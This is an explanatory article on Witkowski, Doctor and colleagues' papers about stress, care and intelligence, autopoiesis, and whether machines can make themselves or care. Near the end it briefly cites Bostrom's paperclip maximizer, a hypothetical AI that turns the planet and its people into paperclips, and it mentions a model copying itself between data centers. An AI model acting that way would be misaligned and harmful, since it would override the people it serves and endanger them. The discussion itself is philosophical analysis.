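# "Toward an Ethics of Autopoietic Technology: Stress, Care, and Intelligence" (2023): The Paper and Its Arguments

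## The paper, its authors and the 2022 model it extends

*Toward an ethics of autopoietic technology* (2023) is a theoretical paper on the relationship between humans and technology, by Olaf Witkowski, Thomas Doctor, Elizaveta Solomonova, Bill Duane and Michael Levin. The journal *BioSystems* published it online on 30 June 2023 and in volume 231 that September, as article 104964. The authors argue that technology is a partner to humans and that the usual view of it as a mere tool is mistaken. They hold that any intelligent agent has to respond to a mismatch between what is and what should be, whether it is an organism, a machine or a hybrid of the two. They describe humans and technology as bound together by "autopoietic" (self-producing) loops of stress, care and intelligence, and conclude that neither an agent's material nor its history should determine its place in ethics. Everything attributed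 to the 2023 paper here is based on its abstract.

*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) gave stress, care and intelligence the technical meanings that the 2023 paper uses. The same five people wrote both papers, and the earlier one, with Doctor as first author, appeared in *Entropy* on 16 May 2022. The 2023 argument is hard to follow without it.

### The Center for the Study of Apparent Selves

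All five authors belong to the Center for the Study of Apparent Selves, a research group in Kathmandu, Nepal, that began by asking what Buddhist philosophy and AI research could learn from each other. Its name alludes to the Buddhist teaching of no-self, which denies that any permanent, single, controlling self exists. The Rangjung Yeshe Institute, a school of Buddhist studies inside a working monastery, hosts the group. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded the Center's early research through a $233,496 grant, *Where Selves Are Mere Appearance*, which ran from 1 March 2020 to 1 August 2022. The grant's stated aim was to produce a handbook pairing Buddhist concepts with practical problems in AI, such as moral decisions and unexpected consequences. The *Entropy* paper appeared during the grant period, and the *BioSystems* paper eleven months after it ended.

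The team had four members when Rangjung Yeshe Institute's *New partnership with the Center for the Study of Apparent Selves* introduced it. Doctor, the director, is a scholar and translator of Tibetan Buddhist philosophy. Witkowski works on AI and artificial life (the study of lifelike processes in software, machines and chemistry) and directs Cross Labs, a research institute in Kyoto. Solomonova, of McGill University in Montreal, studies dreams, sleep and meditation. Duane was an engineering executive at Google for nine years and then its Superintendent of Wellbeing. Levin is a developmental biologist at Tufts University whose laboratory studies how cells and tissues process information. Rangjung Yeshe Institute's *Panelists for the 12th International Symposium* lists him as the Center's lead for developmental biology and regenerative medicine. His field is important to the argument because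 the model of agency in both papers starts from cells.

### Stress, care and intelligence

In 2022, Doctor and colleagues asked how to compare minds that look nothing alike. An octopus and a dog are already hard to rank because they live in such different surroundings. Bioengineers are now producing stranger things, such as "hybrots", in which living brain tissue controls an artificial body. A hybrot has no relatives to compare it with. The authors therefore looked for a feature that every intelligent system shares, and chose the pursuit of goals. They use "goal" in the minimal sense it has in cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems. A system has a goal if it keeps working towards some state despite disturbances, whether or not it knows that it is doing so.

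Three definitions follow from that choice. Stress is the gap between an agent's current state and its optimal state. Care is "concern for stress relief". Intelligence is the degree to which an agent can identify and seek that relief. These definitions don't require an agent to feel anything. For a bacterium in water with too little sugar, the shortfall is the stress, its tendency to respond is the care, and its intelligence is how well it detects the shortfall and acts on it.

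The authors propose comparing agents by drawing a boundary around the largest goals each can pursue, with distance in space on one axis and distance in time on the other. A bacterium tries to manage the sugar nearby, with a little memory and prediction. A dog has a wider area of concern, but it probably cannot care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months. Humans can care about things across the planet and beyond their own lifetimes. The same diagram can include a cell, a person, a robot or an extraterrestrial, because only the size of the goals counts. It also replaces the question of whether something is intelligent with questions of how intelligent it is and in what way, which the authors think suits a world in which minds evolved gradually.

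An obvious weakness of the measure is that an agent can have large goals without being competent. Judged by size of goals alone, someone with an unworkable plan for the next thousand years outranks a skilled surgeon whose concern ends with the operation. The paper partly addresses this by counting only goals on which an agent spends energy. But it also describes intelligence as competence at reaching goals under changing conditions, and it doesn't explain how to weigh competence against the size of the goals.

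### The care light cone and the physical light cone

The authors call the boundary around an agent's goals a light cone. They take the term from physics, where an event's light cone contains everything that could receive a signal from the event, or could have sent one to it, at no more than the speed of light. On a diagram of space against time, these two regions form cones that meet at the event.

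In the 2022 paper, an agent has two such cones. Its physical light cone contains the states it can reach from its present state and the past states that could have led to it. Its care light cone contains the states it cares about, whether or not it can reach them. A person can care about people who will live centuries from now, or about a disaster on the other side of the world, without being able to affect either.

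The paper uses chess as its worked example. Each point on the diagram is a board position, and the physical light cone contains every position that legal moves can still produce. Suppose a player hopes for a ladder checkmate, in which two heavy pieces (rooks, or a rook and a queen) drive the enemy king to the edge of the board row by row. If the player's rooks and queen are already gone, that checkmate is inside the care light cone but outside the physical one. A winning position that is reachable, but so many moves away that the player never considers it, is inside the physical cone but outside the care cone. A perfect player, who saw every possibility in the game, would have a care cone covering all possible boards.

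The first half of the example fits the ordinary meaning of "care" well, but the second half doesn't, because a player who overlooks a checkmate in six moves wants that checkmate as much as any other and only lacks the foresight to see it. So care in this passage means something closer to what an agent can represent to itself as a goal. A caption elsewhere in the paper supports this reading, describing the boundary in terms of the states that agents "can possibly represent or work to change". But if caring about a state already includes being able to represent it, then part of the link between care and intelligence is true by definition, and the authors have discovered less than they seem to have.

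### Duḥkha and the bodhisattva's vow

Doctor and colleagues connect the model to Buddhism by translating the Sanskrit word *duḥkha* as "stress", where English writers usually use "suffering". In Buddhist teaching, *duḥkha* is the dissatisfaction found in all ordinary existence, which keeps restless, craving beings in motion. They argue that both *duḥkha* and "stress" refer to a lasting gap between how things are and how a being would have them, and that this gap makes the being act. On this reading, a cell correcting its chemistry and a person who cannot stop wanting things are two cases of one process.

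Linking stress to *duḥkha* is a bold step, and the argument depends heavily on it. *Duḥkha* ordinarily describes the condition of beings that experience something, whereas stress in the technical sense is a measurable difference between two states. At one point the authors gloss stress as "essentially, unhappiness", which assumes experience without arguing that it is present.

The second borrowing is the bodhisattva, the ideal figure of Mahāyāna Buddhism, who vows to reach awakening for the benefit of all sentient beings. The tradition understands awakening to include omniscience, since nobody can provide for every being without knowing what each one needs. The bodhisattva therefore has two drives, care for beings and insight into how things are, which the tradition treats as inseparable. Part of this insight is that no enduring self exists, a teaching known as no-self. Someone who sees this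 no longer has a reason to favor themselves, and comes to care for others as spontaneously as most people care for themselves.

When someone takes the bodhisattva vow, their care light cone becomes infinite. For contrast, the authors imagine a person with enormous ambitions, who studies distant galaxies for the sake of space travel many generations from now. That person's area of concern is vast but still limited. The vow removes the limit because it covers all beings, wherever and whenever they live. It also extends care to the past, since skilful help depends on knowing how things came to be as they are. The physical light cone does not change, and the authors concede that a person who takes the vow at a ceremony is unlikely to notice any change in their powers. They draw the new bodhisattva as an ordinary human cone inside a field of care that fills the entire diagram. The diagram needs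 both parts, because it would show an ordinary human being if the care were finite and a perfected being outside any context if the finite cone were missing.

This seems hard to reconcile with an earlier passage in the same paper, where the authors write that goals cease to exist if the care light cone shrinks to a point or extends over the whole space of possible states. The second condition looks very much like the bodhisattva's. A Buddhist might accept a self that dissolves at the limit, but the bodhisattva is supposed to have more to do than anyone else, and the paper does not explain how the bodhisattva can still have goals if a care light cone that wide eliminates them.

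### Why others' stress should enlarge intelligence

The central claim of the 2022 model is that an agent becomes more intelligent by making the relief of others' stress one of its own goals. The authors explain this through homeostatic loops, which keep living things alive by measuring an internal state, comparing it with a target and acting to close the gap. If the sensors in such a loop also begin to register another agent's state, the same loop will work to relieve that agent's stress. The first agent then has more states to track and more ways for things to go wrong, so its cognitive boundary has grown.

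Their best biological illustration is gap junctions, channels that let molecules pass directly from one cell into the next. When an injury causes a spike of calcium in one cell, the calcium spreads to its neighbours with nothing to show where it came from, so each cell responds as though the injury were its own. Cells coupled this way pursue goals that no single cell could represent, such as building a hand with the right number of fingers. When the coupling fails, cells can revert to the concerns of single-celled life and treat the rest of the body as their surroundings, which is how the authors describe cancer.

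The biology gives a concrete example of an expanding boundary. It is weaker support for a claim about compassion because, as the authors note, the cells are no less selfish than before and only the self they serve has grown. A bodhisattva is meant to care for beings who remain separate and whose needs conflict, a problem that merged cells do not face.

Other goals can be universal too, so the authors also need to show that care does something for intelligence that a different boundless ambition would not. They compare the bodhisattva with three rivals:

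- Someone who vows to know everything has no explicit drive to change anything. The light cone is supposed to mark what an agent measures and tries to modify, so the pursuit of knowledge covers only half of it and risks passivity.
- Someone who vows to subjugate everyone for personal pleasure has taken on all of space and time in name only. Personal wants are few and predictable, the authors argue, whereas the needs of infinitely many beings are infinitely varied.
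- Māra, the tempter of Buddhist scripture, is the hardest case, because his wish to keep all beings from awakening is directed at others and has no limit. The authors answer that he only wants things to stay as they are, which takes far less measuring and modifying than open-ended transformation.

The answer to the would-be tyrant is fairly persuasive, but the other two are less so. Scientists constantly intervene in the world to learn about it, and Māra's task is easy only if nobody resists. To hold every being back from awakening while countless bodhisattvas work to bring it about, Māra would have to anticipate everything they might try. The authors rightly hedge here, writing that Māra's drive "seems reducible" to preserving the status quo.

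A larger gap lies between the vow and the intelligence that is supposed to follow from it. The paper defines intelligence as a capacity, and making a promise does not confer one. The more modest reading is that the vow starts a process: a person who has taken on everyone's problems has reason to keep learning as long as problems remain. That is plausible, and one could test it, for instance by checking whether artificial agents that must attend to the needs of others learn more general skills than agents that serve only themselves. Doctor and colleagues report no such test. Their argument is entirely conceptual, and even the section meant to approach a mathematical representation of the light cones proceeds by analogy, comparing stress with the error scores that machine-learning systems are trained to reduce.

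### What changed between the two papers

Some of the ideas that look most distinctive in *Toward an ethics of autopoietic technology* had already appeared in the 2022 paper. That paper held that moral standing cannot depend on what a being is made of or how it came to exist, and proposed the being's degree of care as a better guide. It described stress passing between humans and AI systems in both directions. It acknowledged a kinship with enactivism, the tradition that treats mind as the activity of a living body making sense of its surroundings. It also described a cycle in which noticing other agents widens an agent's concern and wider concern increases its intelligence.

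The 2023 abstract calls that circle the stress-care-intelligence (SCI) loop and makes it the basic unit of the theory, so an individual is now a loop that can be identified only by its dynamics. The authors also reach the loop by a new philosophical route. They begin with the German philosopher Martin Heidegger and the idea of *poiesis*, or bringing something forth, and move to autopoiesis, the self-production that the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela saw as the mark of life.

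The third addition is the refusal to make either humans or technology subservient to the other, and here the authors seem to have changed their position as well as their wording. In the 2022 paper's account of how stress passes from a person to an AI system, the person's instructions steer the system towards the output "of best use to the handling human", which describes a responsive tool. A year later the same five authors proposed integration and mutual respect as the default between humans and technology.

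## The stress-care-intelligence loop

### From poiesis to autopoiesis

*Toward an ethics of autopoietic technology* starts its argument from *poiesis*, the Greek word for making. In his essay *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), Heidegger used the word for any process that brings something into presence, such as a silversmith making a chalice or a plant flowering. He ranked flowering higher because a flower opens on its own, while a chalice needs a silversmith.

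Heidegger's essay treats the idea of technology as a means to human ends as inadequate, which makes him a natural starting point for the 2023 paper. His other views fit the paper less well. He thought modern technology had stopped bringing things forth and begun making demands on nature, so that a power station on the Rhine turns the river into a supply of energy on call. He also predicted, without enthusiasm, that cybernetics would replace philosophy. The SCI loop is a cybernetic model that describes cells, people and machines in one vocabulary of feedback, and Heidegger would probably have seen it as a symptom of the problem he described.

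The biologists Maturana and Varela coined "autopoiesis" in Chile in the early 1970s by adding the Greek for "self" to *poiesis*. Maturana later recalled that the word came to him while he and a friend were discussing Don Quixote's choice between a life of arms (*praxis*) and a life of letters (*poiesis*). The word therefore did not come from Heidegger, and its connection with him is philosophical. Maturana and Varela presented the idea in English in a 1974 paper with Ricardo Uribe in *BioSystems*, the journal that published the paper on the SCI loop in 2023.

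Their definition starts with a network of processes that produce components. The network is autopoietic if it meets two conditions:

- The components, by interacting, continually regenerate the network that produced them.
- The components also make the system a distinct unit in space, with a boundary of its own.

A living cell is the standard example of an autopoietic system. Its enzymes drive the reactions that build its membrane and replace worn-out enzymes, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together for the reactions to continue. If either fails, the other soon fails too. An allopoietic system produces something other than itself. A car factory makes cars, but its walls, robots and workers come from elsewhere.

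Self-production is different from reproduction, so a sterile mule is as autopoietic as its parents. Thompson (2025) points out in *Could All Life Be Sentient* that Maturana and Varela were asking what makes an individual living system produce itself, whether or not it can also produce offspring.

Later writers used the term "autopoiesis" more broadly, and *Entangled Autopoiesis* describes a long academic debate over whether it applies to psychological, social and technological systems. Varela himself wanted to reserve it for systems that physically produce their own parts and boundary, and used "autonomy" for the wider class of self-maintaining systems. The 2023 paper uses "autopoiesis" in the wide sense when it describes humans and technology as intertwined in autopoietic loops.

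### What enactivism added

The original theory of autopoiesis had no place for purpose. Maturana and Varela held that a cell's chemistry either continues or stops, and that any purpose we see in it comes from the observer. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use autopoiesis as the basis for a theory about the gap between what is and what should be, because its definition includes no standard for what should be.

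Enactivism tried to supply one. Thompson (2012), in *Living Ways of Sense Making*, traces the change to a paper that Varela gave at Stanford in 1981, which criticized the view that the brain works by representing the world. Varela and Thompson went on to develop the view that living beings bring forth significance by interacting with their surroundings. The usual example is sugar, which has the same chemical structure whether or not bacteria are nearby, but is food only for a creature that can metabolize it. *The Embodied Mind*, in a passage that the Mind & Life Institute quotes from the 2016 edition, therefore places cognition in "the relational domain of the living body coupled to its environment".

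A self-producing system such as a cell has something at stake, unlike a rock, because it ceases to exist if it stops producing itself. The philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that this only distinguishes being alive from being dead. For conditions to be *better* or *worse* for a living system, he thought, the system must also register that it is drifting towards failure and act in time to prevent it. He called this ability adaptivity. It is the closest enactivist counterpart to stress in the SCI loop, since stress also comes in degrees and prompts action before it is too late.

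Some philosophers think the addition created more problems than it solved. In *Living systems*, Villalobos and Ward (2015) compared the two theories and judged the older one consistent, but found a tension in how the enactive approach describes living beings as intentional systems directed at their environment. The 2023 paper cannot easily adopt the older theory instead, because the stress-care-intelligence loop begins with a mismatch that matters to the agent.

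### How the three parts drive one another

The loop in the 2023 abstract is based on the mismatch that every intelligent agent has to respond to. Doctor and colleagues had described most of the loop's parts a year earlier. Stress motivates the agent, since an agent with no mismatch to resolve has no reason to spend energy. Care determines which mismatches the agent spends its energy on. Intelligence is the ability to identify those mismatches and find ways to resolve them.

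The loop closes because intelligence, as the authors define it, includes two abilities with opposite effects. An agent has less stress as it gets better at relieving it, but finds more as it gets better at identifying it. A doctor who learns to read scans sees tumours she would once have missed, and so has more patients to treat. The 2023 abstract makes this step explicit by calling the mismatch "perceived", because an agent has no drive to resolve a mismatch it cannot detect.

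In the loop that Doctor and colleagues describe, greater intelligence leads to more demanding challenges. They conclude that intelligence can never bring lasting peace, although people generally expect being smarter to leave them with fewer problems. They see the bodhisattva vow as a way of gladly accepting this.

Closing a gap is negative feedback, like a thermostat's, and tends to end activity. The growth of the agent's concerns is positive feedback, because each enlargement creates the conditions for another. Levin had described a biological version of the loop in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022). He compares an organism's stress pathways to the hidden layers of a neural network, which sit between its inputs and its outputs. Because very different problems feed into the same pathways, the organism can link any of them to many possible responses. Larger networks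 can be stressed by larger problems, and the shared stress helps the network act on a larger scale.

Doctor and colleagues allow that the loop can break down "in regression", but they don't say under what conditions. Specifying them would make the model more informative, because people who take on more problems than they can handle often respond by caring about less.

### An irrigation controller

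An irrigation controller can illustrate the loop, though neither paper uses this example. Its soil-moisture target is 30%, and its sensor reads 18%. The 12-point gap is its stress. Its care, in the technical sense, is its tendency to use water and electricity to close that gap, and its intelligence is how well it detects and closes the gap. Watering once raises the reading to 26% and reduces the gap to 4 points.

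Suppose the controller learns to water earlier. If it waters when the reading falls to 22%, the same 8 points bring the bed back to 30%, and the gap never exceeds 8 points. To time this well, it needs some memory of how fast the soil dries. If it has learned that the bed loses 2 points a day in hot weather, then at 28% it can register the 12-point gap that five more dry days would produce, while a simpler controller would register only the current 2-point gap. The better controller's concern extends further into the future, so it has more to respond to even though the soil is the same.

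If the controller also receives readings from a sensor in the neighbour's bed, which is at 15%, and uses the same target there, it registers another gap of 15 points. Its total stress rises from 4 to 19, although no soil has dried. Its task is also harder because it now has to compare the beds. Watering its own bed again would overshoot to 34%, leaving that bed 4 points too wet and the total still at 19, while watering the neighbour's bed would bring the total down to 11.

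Doctor and colleagues think this step turns self-regulation into care for others, and they write that it "only requires" sensors to begin facing outwards. The example suggests that helping another agent also requires knowing that agent's target as well as its state. A sensor measures how wet the neighbour's soil is, but not how wet it should be. If the neighbour grows lavender, which likes dry ground, 15% moisture may be about right, and a controller aiming for 30% would harm the plants.

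*Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a fuller version of the same idea, in which an AI's model of the world includes the welfare of other agents and treats their suffering as an error of its own. It adds a parameter that sets how strongly others' distress affects the AI's actions. The irrigation controller would need such a parameter too, since adding the two gaps together already gives a point of dryness equal weight in both beds.

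If someone resets the target for the first bed from 30% to 18% while the soil is still at 18%, the gap falls from 12 points to 0, the pump stays off and the plants wilt. Unplugging the sensor would have much the same effect. A fall in stress does not prove that conditions have improved, because an agent can lower its stress by changing the world, changing its target or no longer measuring the gap.

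Whether the reset removes the stress depends on how stress is defined. Doctor and colleagues measure it against an "optimal" state, a "desired" state and "life-optimal conditions". The reset removes the stress completely if the standard is what the agent desires, but if the standard is what the plants need, the stress is still 12 and the controller has just stopped registering it. The authors also describe the target as "contextual and non-stationary", so they expect it to move, but they don't explain which movements count as progress.

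Lowering a target is sometimes the right thing to do. Some bacteria survive famine by turning into spores, which need almost nothing, and Buddhist practice aims to relieve *duḥkha* partly by letting go of craving. The bacterium's survival shows whether the change was a good one. The controller has no such test of its own target, because the gardener sets it and a bad target harms the plants rather than the controller. Jaeger (2023) generalizes this difference, arguing that organisms, as self-manufacturing systems, can set their own goals, while algorithms receive their target functions from outside.

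### Individuals without an essence

"Toward an Ethics of Autopoietic Technology" describes stress-care-intelligence (SCI) loops as individuals "only by virtue of their dynamics", meaning that nothing permanent underneath the activity makes a loop what it is. A loop lasts as long as its parts keep driving one another, and it changes when the pattern changes. The paper treats permanent, singular essences as a burden on an explanation of agency and holds that the loop doesn't need them.

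This is the Buddhist teaching of no-self in cybernetic terms. Doctor and colleagues cite the monk Nāgasena, who asked a king to find the chariot among its wheels, axle and frame. No part is the chariot, and nothing remains without the parts, so "chariot" is only a convenient name for parts in a certain arrangement. They make the same point with biological examples. A caterpillar's brain is drastically rebuilt as it becomes a butterfly's, and every animal starts as a single cell, which becomes many cells that shape a body before anything like a central self appears.

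"Toward an Ethics of Autopoietic Technology" also argues against an inner controller. To have perfect control over their minds, people would have to know each thought before thinking it, which means they would already have thought it. The alternative is an endless series of controllers, each choosing for the next. The paper concludes that control makes sense only over long periods, as when someone takes up a practice that gradually changes the kinds of thoughts they tend to have. The argument works against perfect control but is weaker against ordinary control, since someone can decide to think about dinner without knowing in advance which dishes will come to mind.

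Even without a fixed self, the theory needs a way to determine how many loops there are. If loops are "intrinsically integrative", as the 2023 abstract puts it, two can join, and there should be some difference between two loops that have become one and two that only influence each other.

### One loop or two

One possible answer, based on the cells in the 2022 paper, is that two loops have become one when neither can distinguish its own stress from the other's. A cell can treat a signal that reaches a receptor on its surface as coming from something else, but it cannot do so with a molecule that arrives through a gap junction. TAME calls this a "wiping of ownership" and adds that sharing the same stress molecules has a similar effect.

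The proposal fits cells well but care badly. Suppose the irrigation controller received only the average of its two beds. With readings of 26% and 15%, it would register 20.5%, which is 9.5 points below the 30% target. Watering both beds once would bring them to 34% and 23%, and the average of 28.5% would be only 1.5 points below the target. One bed would be 4 points too wet and the other 7 too dry, but the controller could not detect either error. Wiping ownership unites the beds by discarding the information needed to help either one, and a bodhisattva, who is supposed to know what each being needs, cannot do without that information.

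Autopoiesis provides a different test, because each system produces its own boundary. *Chemical communication between synthetic and natural cells* (2013) describes communication on this theory as an exchange of disturbances, in which each system compensates for the other's actions and gives them its own meaning. Two systems with two boundaries remain two, however closely they interact. This gives a clear count, but it would also keep a person and a machine separate unless they came to produce a boundary together, which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper's emphasis on integration.

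*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) puts the edge of the self where reliable control ends. A self can then expand to include other agents, depending on how well they coordinate, how reliable they are and whether they share a future. Unlike a physical boundary, this edge can be a matter of degree. But control often runs in only one direction. A gardener controls an irrigation controller, for example, but it has no comparable control over the gardener, so the two might count as one self from the gardener's side and as two from the controller's.

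Doctor and colleagues do not settle when several agents count as one. They write that an enlarged light cone "bears some connection" with agents acting as a cognitive whole, since their areas of care may start to overlap. But two chess opponents care about many of the same board positions, and nobody would call them one agent. Doctor and colleagues also describe a self as a model that agents construct of themselves and of others, which suggests that the number of selves depends partly on who constructs the model. The 2023 abstract bases individuality on dynamics but gives no threshold at which two sets of dynamics become one.

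One could reply that no sharp threshold exists, and a Buddhist would have little reason to want one. But the paper also relies on stress transfer, in which one system signals its stress to a second, which acts to reduce it. This requires two separate systems. If there is no fact about whether a gardener and a controller are one loop or two, there is also no fact about whether the gardener has passed stress to another system or only moved it within a larger one.

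## Whether machines can make themselves and care

The model in *Toward an ethics of autopoietic technology* "applies equally to biological, technological, and hybrid systems", according to its abstract. Whether that is true depends on the criterion: whether a machine pursues a target, whether it produces and maintains itself, or whether anything matters to it. A living cell pursues targets and produces itself, and many enactivists would add that its own survival matters to it. A machine can meet some of these criteria without meeting the others.

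### Pursuing a target

Even something as simple as a thermostat fits the model. Like the irrigation controller, it has stress and a little care in the technical sense that Doctor and colleagues use, because it works to close the gap between the current temperature and the set one. But a factory made all its parts, and few people would think that the cold bothers it.

Doctor and colleagues extend the idea to machine learning, where they see a strong analogy between stress and loss, a measure of how far a system's output is from the expected output. During training, a language model reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If that probability was 1/4, the loss is about 1.39. The training program then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine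 its output) to make the right word more likely. Once the probability reaches 1/2, the loss is down to about 0.69.

The arithmetic fits, but the analogy doesn't establish whose stress it is. The training program calculates the loss and changes the model's weights, so it corresponds to the thermostat and the model corresponds to the room. Training does pursue a target, but it is odd to attribute the stress to a model that neither measures the gap nor acts to close it.

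Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, is a better fit because the agent itself acts to obtain reward. Doctor and colleagues equate negative reward with stress. But whether a reward is negative can depend on an arbitrary choice of zero point. If a designer adds 10 points to every reward in a game with a fixed number of moves, all the penalties may disappear without changing the best strategy.

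They also count clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups by making the distances within each group as small as possible. They admit that such examples may seem far from the goals of living things, but argue that in both cases the goal drives the system towards its future states. Even a marble in a bowl would meet that standard, since gravity drives it towards the bottom.

After training, a language model's weights normally stay fixed and the loss is no longer used. A model that answers a simple question may have no target to compare its answer with, but a model run as an agent does pursue a target. If a user asks it to make a program pass its tests, it runs the tests, reads the errors, edits the code and tries again. Like a thermostat, it measures and corrects, but its target comes from the user, and another user could ask for the opposite.

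### Producing and maintaining itself

Many critics of artificial agency think that an agent needs organizational closure, meaning that it produces the conditions of its own existence. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, define this as a circular organization of efficient causes. An efficient cause is whatever brings something about, as an enzyme does in a chemical reaction. In their main example, protein folding, a cell needs correctly folded enzymes to keep itself going, and the enzymes depend on the cell in order to fold correctly. A system with closure can still take in food and energy from outside, as long as it makes the parts that use them.

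Feedback alone is not closure. A thermostat has a feedback loop, for example, but the loop does not make the sensor or the switch. Rubin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models. They acknowledge that models can now adapt within a conversation, respond to the results of their own actions and carry memories from one session to the next. But only information circulates in these loops. The hardware, energy, training procedure and objectives all come from elsewhere.

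*Autopoiesis of the artificial* (Bianchini, 2023), which *BioSystems* published online less than a month before the paper on the SCI loop, distinguishes an autopoietic system's constant organization from its changing material. A cell, for example, replaces its molecules and remains the same cell. A trained language model, by contrast, lasts because nothing changes its weights.

Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, go further and argue that machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency. They are biologists at Tufts, like Levin, but they reach nearly the opposite view from his. Their argument relies on four claims about agents:

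- An agent maintains its own organization and changes its surroundings for its own benefit, according to its own norms.
- Its life is precarious. It has to find food and avoid becoming food, and it can fail.
- It makes its own material, and its functions are inseparable from that material, whereas software can run on different hardware.
- It has a history, because organisms come from other organisms.

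They conclude that any agency a machine seems to have belongs to the people who made it. They also exclude viruses, since a virus can replicate only by using a host cell. A language model that copied itself between data centers would be similar, because it would still depend on hardware that people built and run.

The claims about history and material are the weakest. The first living things did not descend from organisms, so such descent cannot be a condition of all agency. Bianchini points out that Maturana and Varela defined autopoiesis by the relations among a system's components and left open what the components are made of. He finds that most AI lacks the basic features of autopoiesis but sees no reason in principle why an artificial system could not have them.

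In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel tries to describe an autopoietic AI system using familiar engineering. He is answering the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who doubts that AI can be conscious partly because it is not autopoietic. Schwitzgebel imagines a solar-powered robot that moves towards light when its charge runs low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart without power. When a part fails, the robot orders a replacement, scans it on arrival and installs it only if it is compatible. It can eject a faulty processor and run on the other two until a new one arrives. Sensors inside its plastic shell detect light coming in through cracks.

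Schwitzgebel considers several objections. If autopoiesis has to be continuous, one could put the robot in an acidic environment, where it would constantly have to renew its lacquer coating. If it has to happen at several levels, as it does in a body made of cells, several robots could form a group that recruits and ejects members. The most serious objection is that the robot depends on deliveries. He replies that humans also depend on nutrients they cannot make, such as vitamins.

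That reply works only in part. Most of what people eat is raw material that the body breaks down and turns into its own working parts, while the robot receives its working parts ready-made. Vitamins complicate the critics' case, because some of them help enzymes work and the body cannot make them. Human closure is therefore incomplete too, and the difference is one of degree. But it is a large difference, since the robot only fits motors, sensors and processors that were all made in factories. Schwitzgebel adds that the robot could assemble a leg from three pieces, but this does not change much.

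He also suggests that one could make a case for his desktop computer, which checks itself for errors, repels viruses and sometimes prompts him to buy replacement parts. This stretches the idea too far, since a car's warning light also prompts its owner to buy brake pads.

An AI system that writes code for its successor is closer to reproducing than to producing itself, because it helps build a separate model and may go on running unchanged alongside it. The whole series of models is a better candidate for self-production, since each generation helps to run the process that produces the next. But even if models wrote every line of code, the series would still need chips, electricity and people to decide what to train the next model for. It would come close to closure only if AI systems also ran the factories and power stations.

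### Whether agency can be computed

Some critics think no algorithm could be an agent, no matter what it can build. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, base this view on a distinction between large and small worlds. Organisms live in a large world, where clues are scarce and ambiguous and few problems are well defined. Before an organism can reason about a problem, it has to work out what is relevant. An algorithm operates in a small world of fixed symbols and rules, where every problem is well defined. It cannot identify a problem that those rules do not contain, explicitly or implicitly. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues conclude that algorithms cannot fully capture how organisms find what is relevant, and that agency, which depends on this ability, is not computational.

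Much depends on the word "implicitly". Language models often turn a vague request into a definite task without a rule written for that request. If their training implicitly covers such cases, a small world can include a great many tasks. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues could reply that the model only mimics agency, because things are relevant only to a being that produces itself and strives to persist. That may be right, but then the argument rests on self-production, and the limits of algorithms add little to it.

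Rubin and colleagues call organizational closure "non-computable", meaning that no algorithm can fully capture how a system produces the conditions of its own existence. They do not mean that computers cannot simulate living things. They distinguish non-computability from two related claims, that no finite set of axioms can describe a living system completely and that computational cognitive science cannot explain it. Both of these claims could be true even if a computer could reproduce everything the system does.

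The idea that an organism's organization is beyond computation goes back to the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, and it remains controversial. Mossio and colleagues offered a computable model of Rosen's kind of closure in 2009. Rubin and colleagues object that the model allows computations that never finish. If every computation has to finish, they argue, the model runs into the halting problem, which is that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. They also think the model misrepresents Rosen's scheme. But they concede that computer scientists widely accept the looser definition of computation, which doesn't require it to finish, and they describe their conclusions as provisional.

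The concession matters because computers routinely run programs with no natural end. The software in a digital thermostat runs until someone cuts the power, and a metabolism that never finishes is no different in that respect.

Even if Rosen was right, his result would count against programs more than against machines, because a robot is a physical object and might make its own parts even if no algorithm could fully describe how. Rubin and colleagues see promise in protocells (simple artificial cells) and other chemical systems, and Bianchini considers "chemical" AI the most promising way to connect AI with autopoiesis. So not all the critics rule out artificial systems that make themselves, but the best candidates would be much more like cells than like language models.

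### Whether anything matters to a machine

A machine could make every one of its parts without anything mattering to it. Philosophers influenced by Heidegger use "care" to mean this mattering. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, describes it as the capacity through which people, projects and relationships matter to someone. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's 1979 remark that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". Care in this sense is morally neutral, since drug cartels also care about their operations.

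In *Care at the Edge of Automation*, Rousse (2025) uses the paperclip maximizer as an example of a machine that lacks care. This is Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI that turns the whole planet, people included, into paperclips. It pursues its goal relentlessly but is impervious to the question of why the goal matters. By the 2022 definitions, however, the machine has an enormous care light cone, because it spends energy on a goal the size of a planet. Doctor and colleagues could call its care narrow and dull, as they do the would-be tyrant's, but they could not agree with Rousse that it has none.

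Rousse thinks that our capacity to care probably comes from our being fragile, mortal and dependent on one another. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, which he co-wrote, develops this idea into two conditions for artificial agents, with names borrowed from Heidegger:

- **Being-in-the-world:** The agent is part of its environment. Events can therefore damage or alter its sensors, the parts it acts with, and the policy that links what it senses to what it does.
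- **Being-towards-death:** Unless the agent works to prevent it, it drifts towards terminal states, in which it can no longer act or recover.

An agent in this situation has to keep itself going, and the best way to do that over a long period is to keep many options open. Other agents can add to those options or take them away, so the agent has reason to protect the ones it depends on.

Of the test cases, Schwitzgebel's robot meets these conditions best. It falls apart if it runs out of power, and it acts to prevent this. An engineer might be able to put it back together, but that does not disqualify it, because the embodiment paper defines a terminal state from the agent's own point of view. A thermostat can corrode but does nothing about it. A language model cannot restart itself once switched off, but people keep it running and can load the same weights onto another chip if one fails.

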